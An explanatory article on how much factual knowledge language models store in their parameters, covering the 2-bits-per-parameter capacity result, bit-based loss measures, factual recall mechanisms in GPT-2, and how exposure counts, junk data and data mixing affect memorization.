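# How Many Facts a Language Model Can Store, and Whether a Single Fact Has a Location

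## Facts, bits and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. What it has learned from its training text is stored in a fixed set of numbers, its parameters (or weights). Training adjusts these numbers step by step, and they stay the same afterward. The model can name the capital of France without consulting an encyclopedia, so the information must be somewhere in those numbers. How many facts can a model of a given size store? And does a single fact have a specific location, where somebody could find it, correct it or remove it, or do all the facts share the same numbers?

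### Facts as triples

In this field, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Part 3.3 of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) calls the same three parts name, attribute and value. The definition leaves out grammar, arithmetic skill, and anything a model could work out from something else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) makes the last exclusion explicit with the example of a hacking contest run by a Chinese university's Linux group. A model can't work out the year the contest began by reasoning, so it either stores the year or doesn't know it.

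Language model researchers took the triple from databases. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that fills gaps instead of continuing a text, got 32.3% of about 34,000 facts right, and 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of". Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22% overall, which makes the 32.3% less impressive, but under 2% on the one-to-one relations. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, lists later tests that found further problems with the method. In some, BERT's accuracy collapsed once testers added a negation or an irrelevant statement, and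 in others, surface cues in the wording were enough to guess the answer.

A year later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, asked models questions instead of having them fill in gaps. They fine-tuned T5, a family of Google models, by training the finished models a little further on example questions and answers, and gave them no text to look things up in. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1 for the model with 220 million parameters to 50.1 for the one with 11 billion. They also remarked that the model distributes knowledge in its parameters "in an inexplicable way". They saw a separate drawback in training a model to predict text, which doesn't guarantee that it will learn a particular fact and provides no way to explicitly update or remove knowledge afterwards.

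A quiz score is a poor measure of how much a model has stored, though. The largest T5 had fifty times the parameters of the smallest and scored 1.7 times as high, but it may have stored more than 1.7 times as much. The questions differ in difficulty, and the small model may already have stored the answers to the easy ones. Allen-Zhu and Li raise the same objection to comparisons between larger and smaller Llama models, so they measured knowledge in bits.

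### Bits and loss

One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options. Each additional bit halves the number of remaining options, so specifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂(n) bits. For example, an invented person might be equally likely to have attended any of 300 universities. Eight bits can specify one of 256 universities, so specifying one of 300 takes slightly more, log₂(300) or about 8.2 bits.

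Allen-Zhu and Li built their data from invented people of exactly this kind. The values in their biographies come to the following:

| Attribute | Equally likely values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where the person works, but the employer's headquarters determines it, so it adds no bits. The estimate is rougher for a real fact. Li estimates that the founding year of an institution carries about 9 bits, assuming it lies between 1500 and 2025. If the options are not equally likely, the common ones carry fewer bits. For example, if half the people in a data set graduated from one university, naming that university would convey one bit.

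What a model has stored can be read off its loss. At each step a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If it gives the correct token probability p, the loss on that token is −log(p), and with the logarithm to base 2 this is the number of bits still missing. (Training software normally uses natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.) For the university:

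bits known = log₂(300) − bits missing

A model that has learned the list of universities but nothing about this person gives the right one a probability of 1/300, so all 8.2 bits are missing. At a probability of one half, one bit is missing and 7.2 are known, and near certainty almost all 8.2 are known. The number of known bits can also be negative. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong university, and 1/10,000 on the right one, is missing 13.3 bits, about 5 more than the model with only the list.

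Most answers are several tokens long ("Massachusetts Institute of Technology"). The relevant loss is the sum over the answer's tokens, because their probabilities multiply. An average over the whole biography would be useless here because it would include the loss on stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance", which contain no fact about anybody. Adding up the bits for all the people and dividing by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter. The best-known result in the field is about 2 bits per parameter.

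Researchers test models on invented people because a real person's name can hint at the answer. Petroni and colleagues printed some of BERT-large's log probabilities, including those for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. The model gave Rome and Florence the same score, −1.8. Florence is correct. If the score is a natural logarithm, the model was 2.6 bits short of certainty about Florence, whereas an even spread over the 21,000 or so candidate tokens would have left it 14.4 bits short. So the model seems to hold nearly 12 bits about Conti's birthplace. But its top five answers were all Italian cities, and most people would guess an Italian city from the name alone, so we can't tell how many of the 12 bits are about Conti. Nothing in the name Anya Briar Forger, one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, hints at MIT, so if a model does better than chance on her university,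 it has stored something about her.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the design plainly, and only some of its parts matter for facts. One example is GPT-2 small processing the prompt "The capital of France is". Researchers still like to dissect this old OpenAI model because it is small, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters.

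The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, here one for each word. It then looks up each token's vector in the embedding table, which holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. It consists of several heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), and each head scores the positions up to the current one for relevance, then adds a weighted blend of what it finds there to the current position's stream. The MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix to get a longer row of numbers, one for each hidden unit or neuron, passes them through a function σ that suppresses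 the weak ones, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length:

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

Beckmann and Queloz use an idealized case to explain how this could hold a fact. Suppose one neuron responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge. A single large weight from that neuron to the output direction for "in San Francisco" would then store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Real features rarely line up with single neurons, because a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. MLP layers make up more than two thirds of a large model's parameters, but less in small models, where the embedding table takes a bigger share.

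After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into the probabilities used to compute the loss.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small arrives at "Paris" and other capitals in prompts of this kind, using 15 countries in 15 wordings. The model makes its prediction from the stream at the last word, "is", which starts as only the vector for "is". In layer 9 (they count from 0), a head that attends mostly to "France" copies the country to this position. If one sends the stream directly from there to the output step, "France" is already a noticeable candidate for the next word. The outputs of all the heads arrive with equal weight,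 and the MLP layer that follows cancels some and strengthens others, so that "France" stands out. One layer later, "Paris" overtakes "France" for the first time. Lv and colleagues attribute this change to late MLP layers, which add a vector pointing towards the output vector for "Paris", and they compare it to applying a function, get_capital, to the argument France. The final layer then slightly lowers the right answer's score, which they interpret as a guard against overconfidence.

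To test whether particular heads mattered, they replaced a head's output with its average over prompts about all the countries and measured how far the score of the right capital fell. Averaging erases the information about which country the prompt names. Two heads had the largest effect, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10.

Fetching the subject and recalling the answer are not cleanly split between attention and the MLPs. When Lv and colleagues gave the layer 9 head only the embedding vector of a country, the head's weights produced some correct capitals, so part of the get_capital function sits in an attention head. Beckmann and Queloz also point to studies in which recall typically happens earlier, at the position of the subject ("France"), and attention only carries the result forward. Lv and colleagues examined models only up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which is now small and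 old, and capitals are among the most heavily repeated facts.

### Reciting and answering

A model may complete the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville" and still fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" The example comes from Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier part of the same series, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested how much these two abilities can differ. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, one biography each, with the six attributes always in the same order. The models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when given the preceding words. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

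The models got 9.7% right on average. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which the models got right 33% of the time. In these biographies, the birth date always came directly after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the text, did no better than the small ones. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the text included five biographies of each person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled.

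Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside the models to find out why. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal vector at various points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five shuffled biographies per person, it was almost always right as soon as the person's name was complete. In the single-biography case, the model had stored something like "born on this date, studied that subject at MIT, therefore Meta" rather than the triple (Anya, employer, Meta). A question that supplies only the name leaves out the details the model needs to recall the employer.

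Besides varying the wording, mixing questions into the original training also helps. A model that had seen one biography per person, along with questions about half of the people, answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Saving the questions for fine-tuning was too late to fix how badly the original training had organized the facts.

This matters for counting bits because the loss on a training sentence can be close to zero in either case. For their 2024 capacity measurements, Allen-Zhu and Li mainly used biographies whose wording and order were chosen anew each time they appeared, and checked that fine-tuned models could answer questions from what they had stored.

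Question scores can also miss facts that a model has stored. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose score on open TriviaQA questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 after fine-tuning, while its accuracy at picking the same answers from a list hardly changed. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), much larger frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts tested but fail to produce 26 to 34% of them when they answer directly. Reasoning before answering reduced the failures to 11 or 12%.

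## How the bits stored in a model are counted

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2024 paper on capacity. ICLR, a machine learning conference, reviewed the paper and published a short version in 2025. The figure is based mainly on three of the paper's twelve results.

### Why the facts have to be random

A model could name every capital in the world without any trained parameters, because a programmer could type the list into its code. The minimum number of parameter bits needed to store the capitals is therefore zero, and the same is true of any list of facts that exists before the model does.

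Allen-Zhu and Li therefore draw the facts at random. Nobody can build random facts into an architecture beforehand, so any information the trained model has about them must be in its parameters. They prove a statement about the average over all the data sets the draw could have produced, not about any particular one.

Their main data set is bioS. A program gives each of N people a different name from 160 million possibilities (400 × 400 × 1,000), then picks the person's attributes independently, with every value equally likely. It writes each biography in six sentences, with 50 templates for each, and chooses the templates and sentence order again every time the person appears. This allows about 11 trillion biographies per person, so the same one almost never appears twice. A model can therefore be trained on a fact 1,000 times, in different wording, within a single pass over the training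 text. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is closer to real training than 1,000 passes would be, since a large collection of web pages might include the capital of the United States a million times.

Two variants test whether the wording matters. In bioS-simple, each person has one fixed biography, so 1,000 exposures take 1,000 passes through the data. For bioR, Llama 2 (a language model from Meta) wrote 40 biographies of each person, so 1,000 exposures take 25 passes. bioR reads more like real text, but it covers at most a million people, which already takes up 22 gigabytes.

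In the biographies, only the number of people is easy to change, since the lists of 300 universities and 100 majors are fixed. But facts vary a lot in how much there is to learn. A passport number has far more possible values than a gender and takes more tokens to write. So Allen-Zhu and Li also built bioD, in which the attributes are meaningless codes and five more quantities can be set. Each person has K codes ("Anya Briar Forger's ID 7 is ..."). A code consists of C pieces, each taken from that attribute's list of D permitted strings. The program also draws these lists at random. Each string is L tokens long and uses a vocabulary of T tokens. A model trained on bioD has to learn which names exist, which strings are on each list, and which person has which code.

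### From loss to bits

A model's loss puts a lower limit on the number of bits its parameters must hold, as a very small example shows. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which can only be 0 or 1, and has to learn which of 300 universities one invented person attended. After training, it can name one university if the parameter is 0 and another if it is 1. Its chance of naming the right one is therefore at most 2 in 300, averaged over the 300 possibilities. A second such parameter raises the limit to 4 in 300, and each further bit can at most double it. So if a model gives the right university a probability of one half on average, its parameters must have at least 150 possible settings, which takes log₂(150), or 7.2 bits. Calculating from the loss gives the same result, because identifying one of 300 universities takes 8.2 bits and the model is still missing one bit.

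Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the same reasoning works for a whole data set. If N people each attended one of 300 universities, then

bits in the parameters ≥ N · (log₂(300) − average loss in bits)

"Bits in the parameters" means the base-2 logarithm of the number of settings the parameters can take, so a model with a million 16-bit parameters has 16 million bits. The inequality holds for any training method and architecture, even if the model is sometimes wrong. If a model gives the correct year of someone's birth but not the day, the year still counts.

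For bioD the bound has three terms, because there are three kinds of things to learn. Writing N₀ for the 160 million possible names and measuring all losses in bits, it comes to the following, apart from some small corrections:

bits in the parameters ≥

N · (log₂(N₀ − N) − name loss)

\+ N · K · (C · log₂(D) − value loss)

\+ K · D · (log₂((Tᴸ − D) / D) − first-piece loss)

The name term counts what the model has learned about who is in the data set. It is based on the model's loss on each name at the start of a biography, which is computed from the probability the model gives that name. Even a perfect model has some loss here, because the next biography could be about any of the N people in the data set. The best it can do is spread its probability evenly over them, which gives a loss of log₂(N) bits. A model that has learned no names spreads its probability over all N₀ = 160 million possible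 names, which gives a loss of log₂(N₀) bits. The difference, about log₂(N₀/N) bits, is what a perfect model has learned about each name.

The value term measures how much of each code the model has stored. A code has C pieces with D options each, so it contains C · log₂(D) bits, and the loss on the code measures how much of that information the model is missing.

The last term covers the lists of strings. A model must store which strings exist before it can assign the right one to Anya, and random strings can take many bits. A list of 10,000 strings, each 50 tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, contains about 7.5 million bits, as much as the attributes of roughly 158,000 people in bioS. For this term, the theorem uses the loss on the first piece of each code, since a model that gets the first pieces right must have stored the strings on the list. It also assumes that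 there are many more people than strings on a list, so that every string belongs to somebody.

Leaving out any of the three terms would make the bound too low. When Allen-Zhu and Li broke down their bioD results, the values usually made up most of the total, but in some settings the names or the lists contributed a lot. With all three terms, the bound is almost as good as it can be, because for a model that makes no mistakes it nearly equals the minimum number of bits needed to write down the data set.

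Each of these losses is a sum over the tokens of the name or the value. An average over the whole text would hide how much information is missing. Suppose a biography has 80 tokens, and a model has stored everything about the person except the employer, which is 8 bits. The average loss is only 0.1 bits per token, but over a million people the missing information adds up to 8 million bits. Wordier sentences would lower the average further, although the model would have stored nothing more.

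### A million people

Allen-Zhu and Li call the number of bits learned per parameter the capacity ratio. For bioS and a model with P parameters, it is

R = N · (log₂(N₀) − name loss + log₂(S₀) − attribute loss) / P

Here S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and log₂(S₀) is the 47.6 bits per person from the table in the previous section. The formula drops the term for the lists, so it does not count any bits for learning the names of the 300 universities.

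If a model learns everything there is to learn, the formula becomes

Rmax = N · (log₂(N₀/N) + 47.6) / P

In a data set of a million people, there are 160 possible names for every name in use, so each name takes log₂(160), or about 7.3 bits. Adding the attributes brings the total to 54.9 bits per person, or about 55 million bits for the whole data set. This is slightly low, because picking a million names out of 160 million actually requires about 8.8 bits per name, but the difference is under 3% of the total. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs roughly 27 million parameters to store the data set.

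The same million people can produce very different ratios, depending on the size of the model. A model with 100 million parameters might learn every fact perfectly and still have a ratio of only 0.55 bits per parameter, because there was nothing left to learn. A model with 20 million parameters would need 2.7 bits per parameter to hold everything. If it reaches between 2 and 2.3, it stores 40 to 46 million bits and is missing 9 to 15 bits for the average person, which is somewhere between the information in a university and the information in a birth date. The ratio shows how much fits only when the model is slightly too small or just large enough, so one training run isn't enough. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which reuses the measure of Allen-Zhu and Li to compare architectures, also notes that finding the peak requires varying both the number of people and the size of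 the model.

The number of bits needed to store a name depends on how many people there are. With 10,000 people, each name takes 14 bits, because there are 16,000 times as many possible names as people. With 10 million people, each name takes 4 bits. Each person's attributes take 47.6 bits in either case.

The ratio also depends on which parameters are counted. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but the biographies in bioS use only 3,275 of them, so Allen-Zhu and Li leave the embedding rows for the other tokens out of their count. This reduces GPT-2 small from 124 million parameters to 88 million. The choice is reasonable because the row for a token that never occurs can't store facts about anyone. But dividing by all 124 million would lower a ratio of 2 bits per parameter to 1.4, so ratios from different papers are comparable only if the papers count parameters the same way.

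### About 2 bits per parameter

For the main experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models with 1 million to half a billion parameters on versions of bioS with 10,000 to 10 million people, using 1,000 exposures. They updated GPT-2 slightly, giving it a newer way of encoding word positions and removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. All the models started from random parameters and trained only on biographies, which were joined in random order and cut into stretches of 512 tokens.

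The best model for each data set size stored at least 2 bits per parameter. Deep, narrow models did about as well as shallow, wide ones. Models with a single layer did slightly worse, and Allen-Zhu and Li left them out of the main comparison.

A peak could be a lucky run, so the paper reports two more findings. First, models recalled the facts almost perfectly whenever the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. For the million people above, about 30.5 million parameters should therefore be enough. Second, no model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, so none with fewer than about 24 million parameters could have learned all of the million people. The limits of 1.8 and 2.3 bits are surprisingly close for models that differ in size by a factor of 500.

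The evidence is more limited for larger models. To save computing time, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one model for each data set of 2 million or more people, and they chose its size so that the data would require about 2 bits per parameter. Training one model on 10 million people still took 64 high-end processors eight and a half days. These runs confirm that larger models can also store about 2 bits per parameter, but they can't show how sharply recall falls off around that point. Allen-Zhu and Li's prediction that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits is an extrapolation to a model 14 times as large as the largest in this experiment.

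*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), from another group, repeated the measurement to test whether looping, which means running the text through the same layers several times before answering, lets a model store more facts. It trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, again with 1,000 exposures. Some models went through their layers once and others four times, and both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. The looped models did much better at tasks that require combining facts. The replication covers only the lower end of the size range and reuses the design of the biographies, so it can't rule out that 2 bits is peculiar to data of this kind.

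Allen-Zhu and Li also measured the peak ratio on two other versions of the data, bioS-simple and bioR. It was still about 2, though a bit lower than with bioS. bioS-simple has only one text per person, and their explanation is that a model is trained on this text so often that it starts to use space memorizing which sentences belong to whom. With bioR, they attribute the drop to the irrelevant details that Llama 2 added, which differ each time. The small models lost the most, perhaps because the varied English was harder for them to learn from. Training on 40 versions of every biography doesn't require a model 40 times as large, because the facts are the same in each version and the model seems to store them once.

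The experiments with bioD go further. Allen-Zhu and Li varied one quantity at a time and held the others fixed:

| Quantity in bioD | Range |
|---|---|
| Codes per person (K) | 1 to 50 |
| Pieces per code (C) | 1 to 50 |
| Strings on each list (D) | 10 to 10,000 |
| Tokens per string (L) | 1 to 50 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary (T) | 20 to 40,000 |

The peak ratio was at least 2 bits per parameter throughout, so it made little difference whether a model had to learn a few long codes or many short ones, or whether the bits were in the names, the values or the lists. This is the best reason to count bits rather than facts. If capacity depended on the number of facts, a model should have run out of space at about the same number of codes whether the codes were short or long. However, the bioD models covered a narrower range of sizes than the bioS models. Allen-Zhu and Li adjusted the number of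 people so that the models closest to 2 bits per parameter stayed within a factor of 20 of each other in size.

### Checking that the facts can be used

A model can have a low loss on biographies and still fail to answer questions about the people in them, as the earlier experiment with one fixed biography per person showed. In the slides for their conference talk, Allen-Zhu and Li define "storage" as knowledge that one can extract for other tasks, rather than word-for-word memorization. The ratio can't distinguish between the two, so whether the knowledge can be extracted needs a separate check.

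Allen-Zhu and Li therefore repeated the test from Part 3.1 on the models they had trained on bioS, fine-tuning them on questions about half of the people and then asking about the other half. This time they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that makes only a small, restricted change to the weights. This is a sensible choice because the aim was to find out what the original training had stored. They tried nine settings for the size of the change and report the best one for each model, reasoning that a single success proves the facts were there to be extracted.

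Most models answered questions about as accurately as they recited the biographies. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, with accuracy lower by a factor of 1.2. Even that may overstate the loss, because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. A model that gives the correct university a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45% gets the question wrong, although it is missing only 1.3 of the 8.2 bits.

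With bioS-simple the ratio is also close to 2, although Allen-Zhu and Li say that almost none of the knowledge can be extracted for other tasks. Both can be true because the theorem lets the model use everything earlier in the data when it predicts the next item. The employer therefore counts in full even if the model can name it only after reading the birth date and the university.

### What kind of number this is

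The theorem limits the ratio to 16 for models with 16-bit parameters and to 8 for models with 8-bit parameters. The figure of 2 is what Allen-Zhu and Li observed when they trained their models in the usual way. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that language models "can and only can" store 2 bits per parameter. The "can" is better supported than the "only can", because a single good run is enough to prove that a model can store that much, while the upper limit depends on nobody finding a better way to train. For the main experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li used one set of training settings for each size of data set. They report that the results weren't very sensitive to the learning rate, which is reassuring but doesn't replace a thorough search for the settings that store the most.

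The figure of 2 bits per parameter is a measurement that holds under certain conditions. With only 100 exposures, for example, the peak drops to about 1 bit per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, describe the figure as a measurement at a specific data set size, not a claim about how capacity grows. That somewhat understates the result, since the ratio stayed nearly the same from 10,000 people to 10 million.

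The number is also a lower bound on the information in a model. A model trained on bioS has learned the names of 300 universities and 263 employers, the sentence templates, and enough English to put them together, and the formula leaves all of this out. It also leaves out anything in the parameters that doesn't improve the model's predictions. At 16 bits each, the 27 million parameters for our million people take up about 440 million bits and hold 55 million bits of names and attributes, an eighth of the total. At 8 bits per parameter, the fraction is a quarter.

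At 2 bits per parameter, one person in this data set accounts for about 27 parameters, and her university for about four. The capacity ratio is the total number of bits stored divided by the total number of parameters, so it doesn't show where a fact is stored. It would be the same whether every fact had four parameters to itself or all the facts were spread over all 27 million.

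## How exposure and architecture change the amount stored

### How often a fact appears

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models trained on each fact 1,000 times. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut this to 100 exposures, on data sets describing 50,000 to 20 million invented people, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, storing the data for a million people would take about 55 million parameters instead of 27 million.

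Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model stores rare knowledge, meaning facts it is exposed to only 100 times in training, at 1 bit per parameter. This holds if every fact in the training text is equally rare. Real text mixes rare facts with common ones and with a lot of non-factual material, and this mixture can affect the amount stored more than the number of exposures does.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured more points along the way. They used real facts from a commercial table of 10 million companies, with fields such as founding date and registered capital, and trained models with up to half a billion parameters from scratch. Each fact had one fixed wording, so one epoch (a full pass through the data) was one exposure. They counted facts instead of bits. A model's capacity, in their sense, is the largest number of facts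 it can learn while still getting at least 95% of the answers exactly right. It grew in proportion to the number of non-embedding parameters, and with longer training it followed the curve

C = C* − a · exp(−b · epochs)

where C* is the capacity after unlimited training and a and b are fitted constants. The curve rises steeply at first and is almost flat by about 1,000 epochs. To check that C* was a real ceiling, Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than that and trained it for 3,000 epochs. It still couldn't learn them all.

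The two groups used different data, architectures and measures, but both needed about 1,000 exposures to reach the maximum. Their results differ more at low exposure counts. Lu and colleagues found almost no capacity below about 35 epochs, partly because their 95% threshold assigns zero capacity to a model that gets 80% of the answers right on every set. A count in bits would include most of what that model had learned. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) found a similar effect of frequency in BERT, which recalled about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times in its training text and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times.

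This is partly because a model spends some of its training learning nothing about any individual. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss of a model with 44 million non-embedding parameters as it trained on biographies much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The model first went through a short phase of learning how common each attribute value was. The loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows the lists of universities and employers but not who belongs to which. The model began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau.

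During the plateau, the attention heads learn which earlier words to attend to. The model has to bring information forward from a person's name to predict their employer, and until it does, its errors on the employer hardly change how it processes the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving a model's attention patterns at different points in training and making a new model use them in place of its own. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first model's plateau. It did worse with patterns from very early in training than with untrained ones, probably because the heads had first learned to attend to the words that announce the attribute ("holds a degree in") instead of the name.

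The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Because each person turns up less often in a larger population, the plateau lasts for roughly the same number of exposures per person, however large the data set. It therefore takes up a larger share of a run of 100 exposures than of a run of 1,000. The plateau can't be the whole explanation, though, because the capacity that Lu and colleagues measured kept rising for hundreds of epochs after their models had begun to recall facts.

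Showing some people more often than others shortens the plateau, since the model can learn from the frequent ones which words to attend to. But it then learns the infrequent people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues found that a more uneven distribution helps when training is short or the population is large. To shorten the plateau without slowing later learning, they started with an uneven distribution and evened it out during training, which worked better than any fixed distribution.

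A model that has already had ordinary training can store a few new facts after far fewer exposures. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on questions about personnel records and planted 36 secret eight-digit numbers in the training data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Each number contains about 26.4 bits, of which the adapter stored 4.5 after three exposures, 18.9 after twelve and 23.8 after 48. Space was not a constraint, because the numbers totalled about 950 bits and the adapter had 2.2 million parameters. The hundreds of exposures in the capacity experiments therefore seem necessary for filling a model completely from random weights, but not for storing a single fact.

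An exposure also has to show the model the answer. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model for its own correct attempts. The adapter stored none of the secrets, because the model rarely or never guessed one and so received almost no reward to learn from.

### Facts among other text

Allen-Zhu and Li next diluted the biographies. One eighth of the training tokens came from the usual data, and seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million invented people. They call these biographies junk because the average person in them appears too rarely for the model to learn anything. With 200,000 useful people seen 100 times each, they put that average at 0.2 appearances, but the proportions they give work out to 1.4, which is still very few. They also tried putting a special token in front of every useful biography.

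The table compares each result with a baseline of 100 exposures and no junk data, which gives about 1 bit per parameter. The approximate number of bits per parameter is in brackets.

| Exposures of each useful fact | With junk | With junk and a marker on useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower (0.05) | 2 times lower (0.5) |
| 300 | 3 times lower (0.33) | no loss (1) |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower (0.67) | – |
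| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower (0.77) | – |

The 1.3-fold loss in the last row is relative to a model that was trained on each fact only a tenth as often. A model with 1,000 exposures and no junk stores 2 bits per parameter, and adding the junk reduces that by more than half. The run with junk also takes 80 times as long as the run with 100 exposures and no junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning of the useful facts. They don't trace the cause, but the work of Zucchet and colleagues suggests one. Their models began to make overconfident predictions about people who weren't in the training data as soon as they had learned facts about those who were. In the diluted data, nearly every junk name is new or almost new, so a model that has learned to look up attributes by name will confidently assign the wrong employer to most people. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply,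 and the model would have a lower loss if it ignored names and spread its probability over the whole list of employers. If a marker identifies the useful text, the model can look up names there and use the list elsewhere.

This explanation fits another of the paper's results. When the seven eighths came from repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the model stored the useful facts with no loss. Facts about 1,000 people take up very little space, and once the model has learned them, it makes few mistakes about them that could disturb anything else.

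The model learns that the marker indicates good text only from the fact that the marked biographies repeat and the others don't. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. Gao and co-authors tested a version of this on real web text using MeCo, a method that adds information about each document's source during training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched standard training with 33% less data. The study measured performance on general tasks, though, so it doesn't show how many more facts the model stored.

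Unlike junk biographies, real web text contains a lot that a model can learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with a large collection of educational web pages and found that recall rose suddenly, rather than gradually, as the share of biographies increased. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on biographies of 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up a quarter of the tokens or less. Its accuracy began to climb above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many people, stayed near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When the share of biographies was fixed, recall also jumped with model size, from almost none of the biographies in small models to most of them in slightly larger ones.

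More training barely helped. With biographies making up 20% of the training tokens, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model until each person had appeared about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. The model also had enough capacity. If these biographies contain about as much information as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, the attributes of 320,000 people total roughly 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model should have been able to store several times that.

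Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. It has limited capacity and fills it with whatever lowers the total loss most. In simplified form, suppose biographies make up a share r of the tokens, there are N people, and a biography is t tokens long. Each person then appears r/(N·t) times per token of training text, and a stored bit about that person saves one bit of loss at each appearance. The model could also spend the bit on web text, where it would lower the loss per token by some amount g. Storing the biographies is worthwhile only if

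r / (N · t) > (1 − r) · g

The change is sudden because every person in this data set is equally frequent, so the biographies all become worth storing at about the same point. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so g is smaller and a lower share of biographies is enough to make them worth storing. The inequality doesn't include the amount of training, so if the web text is the better use of the space, it remains so after 3,000 exposures.

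The two groups seem to disagree about whether more training helps. When useful facts made up one eighth of the tokens, Allen-Zhu and Li found that more training recovered most of the loss, while Gu and colleagues saw no recovery at one fifth. The inequality may reconcile these results. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk was biographies of people who hardly ever reappear, which contain almost nothing worth storing. So g is close to zero, and the junk can slow the model's learning but can't offer a better use for its parameters, as web text can. The web text experiment is more relevant to real models, and it gives more cause for concern. Gu and colleagues point out that more than 95% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, a recent family of models, come from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. However, a real fact may also appear on many other pages, while their invented people appear nowhere else.

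The inequality also suggests lowering N by leaving some people out, or lowering t by rewriting the biographies more compactly. Gu and colleagues tried both methods on invented people and on real people from Wikipedia. In each case, the models learned significantly more biographies without losing general ability.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) find in *Cram Less to Fit More* that leaving facts out can help even without a threshold of this kind. Whenever the facts in the training text contain more information than a model can hold, it gets fewer of them right than its capacity would allow. Suppose a model has to learn the universities of many people, at 8.2 bits each, and has room for half of that information. If it stores 4.1 bits about everyone, it gives the right university a probability of only about 6%. If it uses the same total number of bits to store all 8.2 bits about half of the people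 and nothing about the rest, it gets half of the universities right. Real training doesn't spread the bits quite so evenly, but the example shows how a model can use all its capacity and still answer badly.

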